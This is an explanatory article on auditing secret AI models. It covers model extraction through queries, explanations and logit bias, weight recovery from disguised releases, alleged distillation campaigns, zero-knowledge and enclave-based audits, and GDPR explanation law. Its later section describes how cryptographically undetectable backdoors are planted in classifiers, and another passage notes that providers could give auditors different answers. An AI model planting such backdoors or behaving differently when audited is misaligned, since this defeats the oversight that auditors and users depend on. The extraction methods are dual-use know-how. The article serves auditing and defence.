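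If the service returns only yes or no, a copier can change an application little by little until the decision flips, which locates a point on the boundary between acceptance and refusal. Copying a logistic regression this way took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as with probabilities. When the service returned probabilities, a neural network with 2,225 weights took 11,125 queries to copy almost perfectly. With yes-or-no answers or their equivalent, networks of this type took 108,200 queries on average, and the copies still disagreed with the originals in about 1% of test cases.

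### Explanations as shortcuts

Some explanations give the gradient, which is how steeply the output rises or falls as each input changes. For a linear score, the gradient is the list of weights, so one explanation reveals all of them except the constant.

Gradients can also expose hidden units. In the two-unit credit network from earlier, unit A switches on when a borrower with a clean record uses more than a quarter of the limit. At that point, the score's slope rises from −4 to 8 for credit use and from 6 to 12 for delinquency. These increases, 12 and 6, are A's incoming weights, 4 and 2, multiplied by its outgoing weight, 3. The copier cannot tell how to split these products into incoming and outgoing weights, but any split gives the same scores.

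In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018), Milli, Schmidt and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm that searches for such switching points. They proved that, under certain conditions, the algorithm recovers a network with one layer of *h* hidden units in roughly *h* log *h* queries, however many inputs the network has.

A counterfactual explanation tells refused applicants what would have got them accepted. Suppose the bank above refuses anyone with a risk over 50%, and an applicant uses the whole credit limit and has a mortgage of twice their income. The bank replies that it would have accepted them with 36% of the limit in use and a mortgage of 1.52 times their income. If this is the nearest acceptable point in straight-line distance, the line from the applicant's position to that point meets the decision boundary at a right angle. The two changes, 0.64 and 0.48,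 are therefore in the same proportion as the weights, 4 to 3. At the suggested point, 4x₁ + 3x₂ equals 6, so the applicant can work out from this one reply that the bank refuses everyone for whom the sum exceeds 6, but not the probabilities the model assigns.

*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves this for linear models with any number of inputs. If the bank measures distance by adding up the separate changes, a copier may need one more counterfactual than there are inputs. Adding a safety margin, so that applicants who follow the advice with small errors are still accepted, doubles the number of queries. The proofs assume exact counterfactuals and inputs that can take any value, which real application forms don't allow. The result still matters for lenders because banking rules favour linear models.

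People copy a neural network by training a new model on its answers. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) found that counterfactuals help because each one supplies a second example from the other side of the decision boundary. The table gives some of that paper's results and one from Milli and colleagues.

| Network | What the copier received | Queries | Quality of the copy |
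|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Predictions | 1,000 | 95% accuracy |
| Handwritten digits | Predictions and gradients | 10 | 95% accuracy |
| Income over $50,000 | Predictions | 8,059 | 81% fidelity |
| Income over $50,000 | Predictions and counterfactuals | 250 | 92% fidelity |
| Credit card default | Predictions | 4,948 | 89% fidelity |
| Credit card default | Predictions and counterfactuals | 250 | 98% fidelity |

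These are small networks. For two larger image networks, Milli and colleagues found that gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. In *SoK*, a review of 25 studies, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) warn that many experiments change the copying method along with the explanation. In one experiment that made a fair comparison, explanations raised the copies' accuracy by 1 to 9 percentage points. The reviewers conclude that no type of explanation is always unsafe. Much of the risk depends on whether a copier can request hundreds of explanations for invented cases. An online service may allow this, but a bank that writes one letter to each real applicant does not.

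### The last layer of a chatbot

Large language models have far too many weights for this kind of equation-solving, but part of a model can still leak. In its last step, the model multiplies a list of *h* activations by a matrix W, with one row per vocabulary token, to get a raw score for each token. The model's width, *h*, is much smaller than its vocabulary. One version of Llama, for example, has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

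All lists of scores therefore fit into a space with *h* dimensions. With three tokens and a width of two, every list would lie on one plane, and two different lists would be enough to find it. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, collected lists of scores for random prompts until each new list was a combination of earlier ones. For an open model with a width of 2,048, this happened after 2,048 lists. The same lists reveal W, except for an unknown *h* × *h* matrix that mixes its columns.

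Commercial services did not show all the scores. OpenAI's service returned probabilities for only the most likely tokens, but it let users add a bias to the score of any token they chose. A copier could work out the full list of scores by raising tokens into the visible range and correcting for the bias. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two of its older models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost under $2,000.

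OpenAI and Google then restricted queries that combine the bias with probabilities, which makes the attack much more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never offered the bias setting, so its models were not vulnerable. The researchers say in an accompanying post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), that they probably cannot extend the method to a whole model, because it works only on a purely linear step.

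The restrictions also affected people who weren't trying to copy a model. *Logits of API Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* describes how the same leak can show that a provider has silently changed its model, or that two providers' models share an ancestor. This would help an auditor who gets different answers from a bank or chatbot on two occasions and wants to know whether the model changed in between.

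### Weights in disguise

An owner might prefer to release the weights in a form that people can run but not read. Wang and colleagues proposed TaylorMLP in 2024 to do this for language models. It replaces the weights of the MLPs with the coefficients of a Taylor series, a sum that approximates a curve near a chosen point. Users could run the converted model on their own computers, up to eight times more slowly than the original, but the method was meant to stop them from recovering the weights or training the model further.

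For each weight W, the owner publishes several coefficients:

Θₙ = W × f⁽ⁿ⁾(x) / n!

Here f is the function that each hidden unit applies to its input, f⁽ⁿ⁾ is its *n*th derivative, and x is a number that depends on another secret weight. One coefficient is not enough to find W because x is also unknown, but dividing one coefficient by another cancels W and leaves x as the only unknown.

Suppose f(x) = x³, which is simpler than the functions real models use, and the owner publishes Θ₁ = 60 and Θ₂ = 30. Since Θ₁ = 3Wx² and Θ₂ = 3Wx, dividing the first by the second gives x = 60/30 = 2. Substituting x = 2 into the formula for Θ₂ gives 30 = 6W, so the secret weight W is 5.

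In *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) recovered between 99.76% and 100% of the disguised weights in six models, with up to 13 billion weights each, to within 1% of their true values. Recovering the largest model's weights took less than ten minutes on a computer without a graphics processor, at an estimated cost of $0.22.

TaylorMLP's designers had shown in tests that it was accurate and slow, but had not proved that recovering the weights was hard. Yang and colleagues want future schemes to come with such proofs and to be tested against attacks before release, because an owner cannot withdraw a disguised model once people have downloaded it. Even with a proof that nobody can recover the weights, users could still distil the disguised model into a faster one of their own.

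### Copying by distillation

Distillation does not recover the original weights, but a competitor may not need them. Competitors usually see only a chatbot's text, not the full probabilities that the standard distillation loss uses, so they train their own model on large numbers of the chatbot's answers. "Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" (2024), which describes copying the last layers of OpenAI models, says that stealing or distilling a model would generally not be cheaper than training one.

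In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleges that the companies extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests, in breach of the American companies' terms of use. The Chinese companies allegedly used resellers that hide where requests come from, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. Some allegedly also collected models' written reasoning, from which a student model can learn how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself.

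The agencies call distillation itself legitimate and useful in research, but object to how the companies got access and what they did with the answers. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models.

How much distillation contributed to the companies' progress is much less clear. The agencies call it the core of the companies' development strategy and say it saved them time and money. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's separate figures on seven Chinese labs measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector.

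The number of tokens isn't enough to settle the question. Billions of tokens are a small fraction of the trillions used to train a large model, but carefully chosen examples of reasoning may be far more useful than the same amount of web text. Some of the advisory's details are also inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025 and both American models came out after mid-2025. This does not refute the accusation, but it is a reason to want better evidence before accepting the agencies' estimate of how important distillation was.

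The alleged copying was done through products anyone can buy, so withholding the training data or an internal evaluation from a regulator would not have prevented it. Hiding the model's written reasoning might have made the copying less effective, but it would also have deprived users and auditors of something they can examine.

### Who could game a disclosed model?

The case for secrecy is strongest when the people being scored can easily change the inputs and try again repeatedly. Tramèr and colleagues give spam, malware and fraud detection as examples. A spammer can rewrite a message in many ways and needs only one version to get through. With a copy of the filter, the spammer can test every version without alerting the filter's owner.

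A borrower has much less freedom. In the five-factor scorecard, the 40-year-old applicant with an old delinquency and half the credit limit in use has 14 points and an estimated risk of 14.0%. The applicant cannot change their age or erase the delinquency, but could pay off the card with a relative's money just before applying and borrow again afterwards. That would lower the score to 9 and the estimated risk to 2.8% without making the applicant a safer borrower. Paying off the balance for good would lower the score by the same amount, and the bank would presumably welcome it. The bank can make the trick harder by using the average balance over several months, which is better than hiding the rule from everyone.

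Rotterdam's objection was weaker still, because its model relied most heavily on age, which is hard to falsify. The city could have withheld the few inputs that people can easily falsify and disclosed the rest. On X, by contrast, anyone who reads that copying a link counts 40 times as much as a like has a reason to ask followers to copy links. Such requests help only if they raise the model's prediction that people will copy the link, and X can change the coefficient if that happens.

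Researchers have measured copying much more thoroughly than gaming. Tramèr and colleagues and Milli and colleagues mention gaming as a reason for secrecy, but their experiments measure only how well a model can be reconstructed. An owner who objects to disclosure because of gaming should therefore say which inputs people could change and how much that would reduce the model's accuracy.

### What protection costs

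Rounding the reported risks barely affects applicants, but it also does little to prevent copying. If the bank in the first example reported risks of 5%, 27% and 18%, the outsider would calculate weights of about 1.95 and 1.43 instead of 2 and 1.5. For someone who uses half the limit and has a mortgage equal to a year's income, the copy would estimate a risk of 36.8%, compared with the bank's 37.8%. In tests on somewhat larger models, Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding probabilities to four or five decimal places made no difference to the attack. Rounding to two or three places weakened it, but it still worked far better than an attack that used only the model's decisions.

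Reporting only the decision makes the model harder to copy but gives applicants and auditors less information. Applicants would not learn whether they had narrowly missed the cut-off. An auditor who submits matched applications from a man and a woman would see no difference if the model rated the woman as riskier but refused both.

Query limits can stop someone from copying a large network, but 250 queries for counterfactuals may look like ordinary use. Aïvodji and colleagues add that a copier can spread queries over several accounts. The limits may hinder an honest auditor more than a copier. The reporters in Rotterdam scored every record in the training data twice just to measure the effect of sex, which a limit of a few hundred queries would have prevented.

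Owners can also make explanations less precise. Oksuz and colleagues describe counterfactuals with added randomness that made copying only slightly easier than giving no explanation, while keeping some of their value to applicants. In another test, however, altering the explanations changed the copies' accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points. Offering applicants one suggestion instead of several also reveals less about the model, but they may be unable to follow it.

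The three US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This could seriously undermine audits, because an auditor who sends thousands of varied prompts from a new account may look like a distiller. The provider would then give auditors different answers from those other users get, as in the Volkswagen case, even if it did not intend to deceive them.

Confidential disclosure avoids most of these compromises. An auditor bound to secrecy can receive exact probabilities and gradients with no limit on queries. An owner who insists on secrecy is also better placed to keep trade secret protection. But the public has to trust the auditor's conclusions, and a refused applicant still needs a separate explanation. If the auditor receives the weights, a single leak could make them permanently public.

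## Can auditors examine a model without receiving it?

An owner who fears a leak can let an auditor examine a model without handing over its weights. The owner can run the auditor's test and prove mathematically that it ran correctly. Alternatively, both sides can load their material into a computer that neither can look inside, or the auditor can work on the owner's machines under supervision.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

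Before auditing a hidden model, an auditor needs to know that the owner won't swap it for another one halfway through. A cryptographic commitment fixes a value without revealing it. The owner combines the file of weights *w* with a long random number *r* and publishes

c = H(w, r)

H is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second file that gives the same string, so the owner cannot change the model later without anyone noticing. Without the random number, anyone could work out a small model such as the five-factor scorecard by hashing every plausible set of points until one matched.

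A zero-knowledge proof lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, write the statement as

C(x, w) = y

For a credit model, *x* could be a loan application, *w* the secret weights, *y* the score and C the model's calculation. The proof shows that the prover has weights for which the equation holds. If C also hashes the weights and compares the result with the commitment, the prover must have used the committed model.

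The prover first has to turn the calculation into simple conditions. In the two-unit credit network, unit A adds up its inputs to get *a* = 4*u* + 2*d* − 1 and passes on the larger of *a* and zero. Three conditions allow only the right answer:

A × (A − a) = 0, A ≥ 0, A ≥ a

For a borrower who uses half the credit limit and has a past delinquency, *a* is 3, so A must be 3 and the score is 9. If a bank entered A = 0 to report a score of 0, that value would satisfy the first two conditions but break the third, because 0 is less than 3.

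A large network produces billions of such conditions. The prover encodes them as polynomials, and the verifier checks the polynomials at a few random points. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 can agree at no more than 1,000 points. If the verifier picks one point at random from two billion, a false polynomial has at most a one-in-two-million chance of passing, and further checks reduce that chance. The prover also mixes in random numbers so that the checked values reveal nothing about the weights.

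### How ZkAudit works

Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, use these tools for a complete audit, from training data to result. Their protocol, ZkAudit, has four steps:

1. The owner publishes a commitment to each training example.
2. The owner trains the model, starting from random weights or a public model. A public source of random numbers determines the order of the examples. For each batch, the owner proves that the new weights follow from the old ones and the committed data.
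3. The owner publishes these proofs and a commitment to the final weights.
4. The auditor proposes a function F(data, weights). The owner computes it and publishes the result, with a proof that F ran on the committed data and weights.

The data and weights stay secret, but the architecture is public, and the number of commitments reveals how many training examples there were. The result of the function F is also public, so the owner has to agree to F first and would refuse a function that output the training data.

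The researchers tested ZkAudit on small models, including a film recommender. The largest was MobileNet v2, an image classifier with about 3.5 million weights at full size. Proving one training step on one image took 48 to 328 seconds, depending on the precision of the arithmetic, but checking the proof took a hundredth of a second. The proofs need whole-number arithmetic, which lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points on three image datasets. The researchers trained the models in full but did not generate every proof, so they estimated the total cost. The cheapest provable training run within one percentage point of normal accuracy would cost an estimated $282.

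They also priced several audits:

| Question | What the function does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Where does a film rank among all films, to within 5 percentage points? | Compares it with 600 sampled films | $0.42 |
| The same, to within 1 point | Uses 14,979 samples | $10.59 |
| Does the training set contain anything similar to a given picture? | Compares the picture with all 1,020 training images | $108 |
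| How would recommendations change if the training had been different? | Trains the model twice | $8,456 |

The first two audits test whether a system is suppressing an item. Their sample sizes come from a standard formula, the Hoeffding bound:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable error and δ is the chance of exceeding it. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, *n* is 600. Making the estimate five times as precise takes 25 times as many samples.

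The picture audit gives a rights holder evidence that a work was absent from the training data, which questioning a model cannot provide. The proof covers every training example, but it depends on the agreed measure of similarity, which might miss a cropped or redrawn copy. The audit also cost about ten cents per image, so at that rate auditing a training set of a billion images would cost about $100 million.

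### The largest model proved so far

Language models are thousands of times larger than MobileNet. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one calculation by a Llama 2 model with seven billion weights. In April 2026, Bicakci's *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* still described such proofs as computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of weights.

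Seven months later, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, a system for proving that a committed model produced a given reply. Its developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of them active for any one token. This appears to be the largest model anyone has used in such a proof, although *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) had already described a provable version of a DeepSeek model.

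Proving inference is slow, but no longer impractically so. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve runs on a single H100, a processor widely used for AI. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and a client can check it in 17 seconds. Per processor, proving took about 72 times as long as running the model, and about 94 times as long at the heaviest load.

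An auditor could use such proofs to catch a company that treats auditors differently from everyone else, as Volkswagen's software did. The auditor tests the model behind a published commitment, and users check their own replies against the same commitment. If the company switched to another model after the audit, it could not produce valid proofs for its replies.

However, FlashProve's proofs cover less than a user might assume. Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that by default each proof checks only one token, the model's top choice after the preceding text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. Chatbots usually choose at random among likely tokens, and FlashProve does not check that choice. If a provider cuts a reply short, the shortened reply still passes the check.

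Solberg's own system, Sable, covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the point where it ends. Proving a 4,096-token sequence from Qwen2.5-32B, a model with about 32 billion weights, took 92.5 seconds and cost 6.4 cents. But the proofs are not zero-knowledge, because each one reveals some numbers calculated from the weights, much like the answers that let outsiders solve for a bank's logistic regression. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights, so the current version suits only models whose weights are already public.

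Both systems' proofs also cover a whole-number version of the model. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that companies serve a version that uses decimal arithmetic with rounding. The two can diverge, especially over long texts. Solberg's whole-number model and the original have the same top choice for the next token at only 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's whole-number model disagrees with the original at 7% to 9% of positions.

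A company can remove this mismatch by serving the whole-number version to its customers. Solberg's software for this generated text about as fast as a common compressed version with one user and 79% as fast with 32 users. Song instead proposes leaving the served model unchanged and checking random pieces of its calculation, allowing for rounding errors. Under Song's default settings, though, a provider could get just under half of the calculation wrong and never fail the check. The allowance can be stricter, but proofs then need more samples and take longer.

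Proving how a large model was trained is much further from being practical. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proofs of training for models with up to 13 billion weights, but each proof covers a challenge of only 512 tokens. The proof for the largest model took 131 seconds. At that rate, covering a training run of a trillion tokens would take one machine about 8,000 years. For now, ZkAudit's second step is practical only for small models or spot checks.

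### Running the audit in a sealed computer

Some processors can set aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, and encrypt its memory. The computer's operator can start a program there but cannot read or change its data. An outsider confirms which program is running through remote attestation, which Bicakci describes in detail. The outsider sends the enclave a fresh random number. The chip returns it with a hash of the loaded software and signs both with a secret key. The outsider then checks that the signature traces back to the chip's maker, that the hash matches approved software, and that the random number is the one they sent, which rules out a replay of an earlier session.

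*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses an enclave to test a model whose owner and auditor don't trust each other. The owner encrypts the weights so that only the enclave can read them, and the auditor does the same with the test questions and the program that marks the answers. The enclave runs the test, releases only an overall score, and signs a record that ties the score to hashes of the model and the test. The record is added to a public log. The owner never sees the questions, so they cannot train the model to do well on them.

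The same method can protect users after the audit. The owner loads the model into another enclave, which runs it only if its hash matches the one in the log. Each reply comes with a signed record showing that it came from the model with the published score.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with Llama 3.1, a model with eight billion weights. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations.

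| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave itself barely slowed the model. Most of the extra cost came from running on an ordinary processor instead of a GPU, the type of chip normally used for AI. By the researchers' own prices, the enclave cost 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's introduction gives 21.7 times, but that is the ratio for the ordinary processor without an enclave. The researchers expect the ratio to be about five with GPUs that have built-in enclaves.

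Accuracy was lower because the researchers stored each weight in only four bits to fit the model in the enclave's memory, while the GPU ran it at higher precision. An enclave can do this compression itself and certify that the compressed model came from the full one. This certification does not show that the two behave alike, so a score for the compressed model is weaker evidence about the full one.

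Everyone involved has to trust the maker of the hardware, which in this prototype was Amazon. Researchers have broken enclaves, for example by inferring secrets from memory access patterns. Running the audit on several makers' chips would make the result harder to fake, but it would also put the weights in several places, and a flaw in any one chip could expose them. Song adds that this approach ties an audit to particular chips and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

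The largest models do not fit into one enclave because companies spread them over many processors. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore check only samples of the training computation. They designed their method for a customer who pays a company to train its secret model further on the customer's data. They divide the training into blocks of a few layers and a few steps each. During training, the company sends the customer hashes of the numbers that pass between blocks. Afterwards the customer picks some blocks, and an enclave recalculates them and compares the results.

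Sampling works well against widespread cheating. If the company falsified 5% of the blocks, 60 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If it changed a single block out of 1,000, perhaps to plant a hidden behaviour, 60 checks would have a 6% chance of finding it.

Bicakci applies attestation to individual decisions, using the example of a public agency that scores grant applications with a secret model. Each applicant's record links the original application, the model, the scoring rules and the result. With a similar record, an auditor could confirm for a refused borrower that the bank ran its declared model on the unaltered application. The record would not explain the decision or show that it was fair. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues note in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) that a trusted computer can confirm where its data came from but not whether the data are correct.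 An enclave could have certified every score from Rotterdam's fraud model, even though the city's training data overstated fraud.

### Working on the developer's premises

Under supervised access, the auditor works with the real model but cannot take it away. The developer may provide a locked-down computer on its own premises, like the disconnected machine that Rotterdam offered reporters before it withdrew the offer, or a research interface that runs the auditor's code alongside the model and returns the results. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US research project, offers such an interface for open models. Researchers send it code that reads or changes activations, so they can fit probes or test features without having the weights on their own computers. A developer could do the same for a secret model, though it would have to limit the data it returned, since enough exact activations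 could help someone rebuild parts of the network.

Most known arrangements with outside testers have offered less than that. In August 2024, the US government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. That November, it and its British counterpart published the results of their tests on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They examined the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development and tried to get around its safeguards, testing its behaviour without reading its weights.

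METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, got more access to OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. It could read some of the model's written reasoning, which OpenAI hides from ordinary users, and OpenAI answered questions about how it had trained the model. In return, METR had to let OpenAI's legal and communications staff approve its report before publication. METR disclosed this condition, but readers cannot tell whether the review changed the report.

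Waiwitlikhit and colleagues doubt that outside auditors are generally practical. An auditor needs rare expertise, strong security and the trust of both sides. A rights holder who is suing a developer may not accept an auditor whom the developer chose and paid. The developer can also watch the auditor work, and could supply a different model from the one it serves. A commitment would help detect such a substitution, because an auditor on the premises could hash the weights and compare the result with the published string.

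| | Zero-knowledge proof | Trusted hardware | Supervised access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor learns | The agreed result | The agreed result | Whatever the developer lets them examine |
| Whom people must trust | Nobody, if the cryptography and software are sound | The chip maker | The auditor, and the developer to supply the real model |
| Main cost | Dozens of times the model's normal computation | Five to 50 times the normal cost | Experts' time and security |
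| Freedom to explore | Little, because each question needs an agreed calculation | Little, because both sides approve the test first | Considerable, within the developer's limits |

A proof best suits a dispute in which the two sides agree on the question but have no third party they both trust. Scaramuzza and colleagues recommend full zero-knowledge auditing for audits on demand rather than for every output of a busy service. Trusted hardware is better for running a large standard test at reasonable cost, provided both sides trust the chip maker.

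### Deciding what to ask

With both proofs and enclaves, somebody has to choose the question first, and faster computers won't change that. Scaramuzza and colleagues observe that auditing by definition requires a baseline fixed in advance, such as a technical specification or a legal rule. This describes the last stage of an audit well, but the earlier stages often consist of finding out which rule a system might be breaking.

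Once reporters suspected that Rotterdam's fraud model treated women differently, the city could have proved the size of the effect without releasing the model. But nobody would have asked for a proof about the shortage of young people in the training data without first noticing the shortage. And someone who asked for a proof about parents without knowing which inputs were linked would have received a correct answer about combinations of inputs that no real person could have.

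An auditor could try to explore a model by requesting one proof after another. A zero-knowledge proof hides everything except the answer, but enough answers can reveal the model. Three exact risk estimates were enough to copy the logistic regression with two inputs, and attaching a perfect proof to each would not prevent this. An owner would therefore have to limit the number or precision of the answers, as it would for any other user.

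Combining the methods makes more sense. A few auditors bound to secrecy could explore the model under supervision and turn what they find into precise tests. The owner could then run those tests in an enclave, or prove the results, each time it released a new version. The public would still have to trust the auditors to have looked in the right places, but would not have to trust them to report the results honestly.

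### Behaviours that no efficient test can find

Auditors may miss something that the model's trainer wanted to hide, even if they can explore the model without limits. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret signal. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors are undetectable by any efficient test, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

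One of their methods works on any classifier and defeats auditors with only black-box access. The trainer adds a component that checks for a digital signature hidden in small details of the input, such as the last digits of its numbers. If the signature is valid, the component changes the decision. Only someone with the secret key can produce valid signatures, so an auditor could send billions of queries without triggering the backdoor. An auditor with the weights might notice the extra component.

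Another method hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a technique in which the trainer picks the weights of the hidden units at random and trains only the final layer. Each hidden unit computes

cos(2π(w · x + b))

A dishonest trainer chooses a secret direction *s* and picks the random weights so that w · s is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *s* to an input then shifts the sum inside every unit by about that amount. Since cos(2π(z + ½)) = −cos(2πz), every unit's output changes sign, and so does the final score. If the bank accepts applicants with a positive score, anyone who knows *s* can turn a refusal into an acceptance. The weights look like ordinary random numbers to anyone who doesn't know *s*.

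The proof assumes that no efficient program can solve continuous learning with errors, a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is hard but have not proved to be hard. It also assumes that the trainer controls the random choices. Under a different assumption, the researchers extended the result to simple networks with one hidden layer, but not to large language models. The proof therefore does not show that today's chatbots contain such backdoors, or that auditors' usual methods are useless. AuditBench's investigators found many planted behaviours by asking varied questions. But an auditor who finds nothing cannot rule out a backdoor, even with the complete weights.

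Proofs of training could help where inspecting the finished model fails. The backdoor in the random Fourier features depends on the trainer's choice of random weights, so an auditor could require the owner to take those numbers from a public source and prove it used them. ZkAudit, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' protocol, already does this for the order of the training examples, and it would have to be extended to the starting weights. The proof would still not protect against a backdoor planted through the training data, because it shows that the owner trained on the committed examples, not that the examples were harmless.

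## What does the law require developers to disclose?

Cryptographic proofs and sealed computers let a model's owner answer questions about it while keeping it secret, but the owner has little reason to use them unless someone can demand an answer. In the European Union, Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles a person refused credit by an automated system to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The leading ruling on what that phrase means is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court.

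### A €10 phone contract

The customer, called CK in the judgment, wanted a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy enough. Austria's data protection authority ordered the bureau to explain the assessment. The bureau had said only that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and it objected that trade secrecy entitled it to say no more. In 2019, an Austrian court found this explanation inadequate. The ruling became final, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, decided that the bureau had done enough, so CK learned nothing new.

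CK then went to Vienna's administrative court, which noticed that the bureau's information showed her credit standing as very good, even though the real assessment had led to her being refused a €10 contract. The explanation seemed to describe a different calculation from the one that led to the refusal.

The Vienna court asked an expert what the bureau would have to hand over. The expert listed four things as a minimum:

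- the personal data about CK used for each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value the bureau gave CK for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value, such as an age band

To let CK check this information, the expert also wanted a list of scores the bureau had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. For the five-factor scorecard described earlier, the four items would amount to nearly the whole model. CK could use them to recompute her score, and a rival bureau could use the formula.

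### What the Court of Justice decided

The Court of Justice held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision about them came about. The company must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data, so that they know the reasons for the decision and can contest it.

The judges did not adopt the expert's list. They said that a complex formula, or a description of every step in the calculation, would not be enough because neither is concise and intelligible. For a credit profile, it might be enough to tell the person how much a change in their data would have affected the result. CK was also entitled to an explanation of why the real assessment differed from the one the bureau had described to her.

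This is sensible as far as explanation goes, but the expert also listed the formula as a way to check the explanation.

### Who decides what is a trade secret?

Under the EU's 2016 trade secrets directive, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known or readily accessible to people in the field, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A closely guarded file of weights normally meets all three conditions, but a table of points that a bureau prints in every refusal letter does not qualify because it is no longer secret.

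Trade secret protection is weaker than patent protection. The directive generally allows people to study and test a publicly available product unless they have a valid duty not to, for instance under a contract. A competitor who rebuilds a model from its answers may therefore have broken the terms of use without violating a trade secret. This helps explain why owners are reluctant to disclose anything that makes copying easier.

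If an owner claims that secrecy outweighs the right to an explanation, the Court of Justice ruled, the owner must hand the allegedly secret information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a law that generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret. The judges found this law incompatible with the GDPR because it fixed the outcome in advance.

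In trade secret lawsuits, the EU Trade Secrets Directive already lets judges limit access to documents and hearings to a small group, which must include at least one person from each side and that side's lawyers. Judges can also publish a version of the judgment with the secrets removed.

### Can anyone check the explanation?

The Vienna court asked whether the information people receive must let them check that the decision was based on it. The Court of Justice answered only in part. A company must explain the procedure it "actually applied", so it breaks the law if it explains a different one. But CK has no right to some of what she would need to check whether it has done so. She can see the data held about her, correct mistakes in it, and obtain the credit profile that the phone company received. The formula might be shown only to the authority or the court.

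Under the judgment, that authority or court decides how much the person may see. The judgment does not mention testing whether the explanation is true, although the Vienna court had suggested this too. Authorities can test it, because the GDPR lets them demand all the information they need for their work. With the formula and CK's data, an official could recalculate her score and check whether "equal weighting" was accurate. The official would also need to know that this formula was in use on the day of the refusal, which the bureau could prove if it had published a cryptographic commitment beforehand.

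The words "actually applied" also make it harder to rely on surrogate models. If a bank explains its refusals with a decision tree that agrees with its real model 96% of the time, the tree is not the procedure the bank applied, and in 4% of cases it gives a different result from the model. The judgment does not discuss surrogates. Read literally, it would allow the bank to use the tree as an illustration but not as the explanation of a particular refusal.

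### A model nobody can explain

The Court of Justice also held that a calculation's complexity does not release a company from its duty to explain. The judges suggested telling people how a change in their data would have changed the result. A company can do this with any model by running it again with different inputs, without understanding the weights. So although the ruling could be read as a ban on using unreadable models for such decisions, the explanation the judges suggested does not require a readable model.

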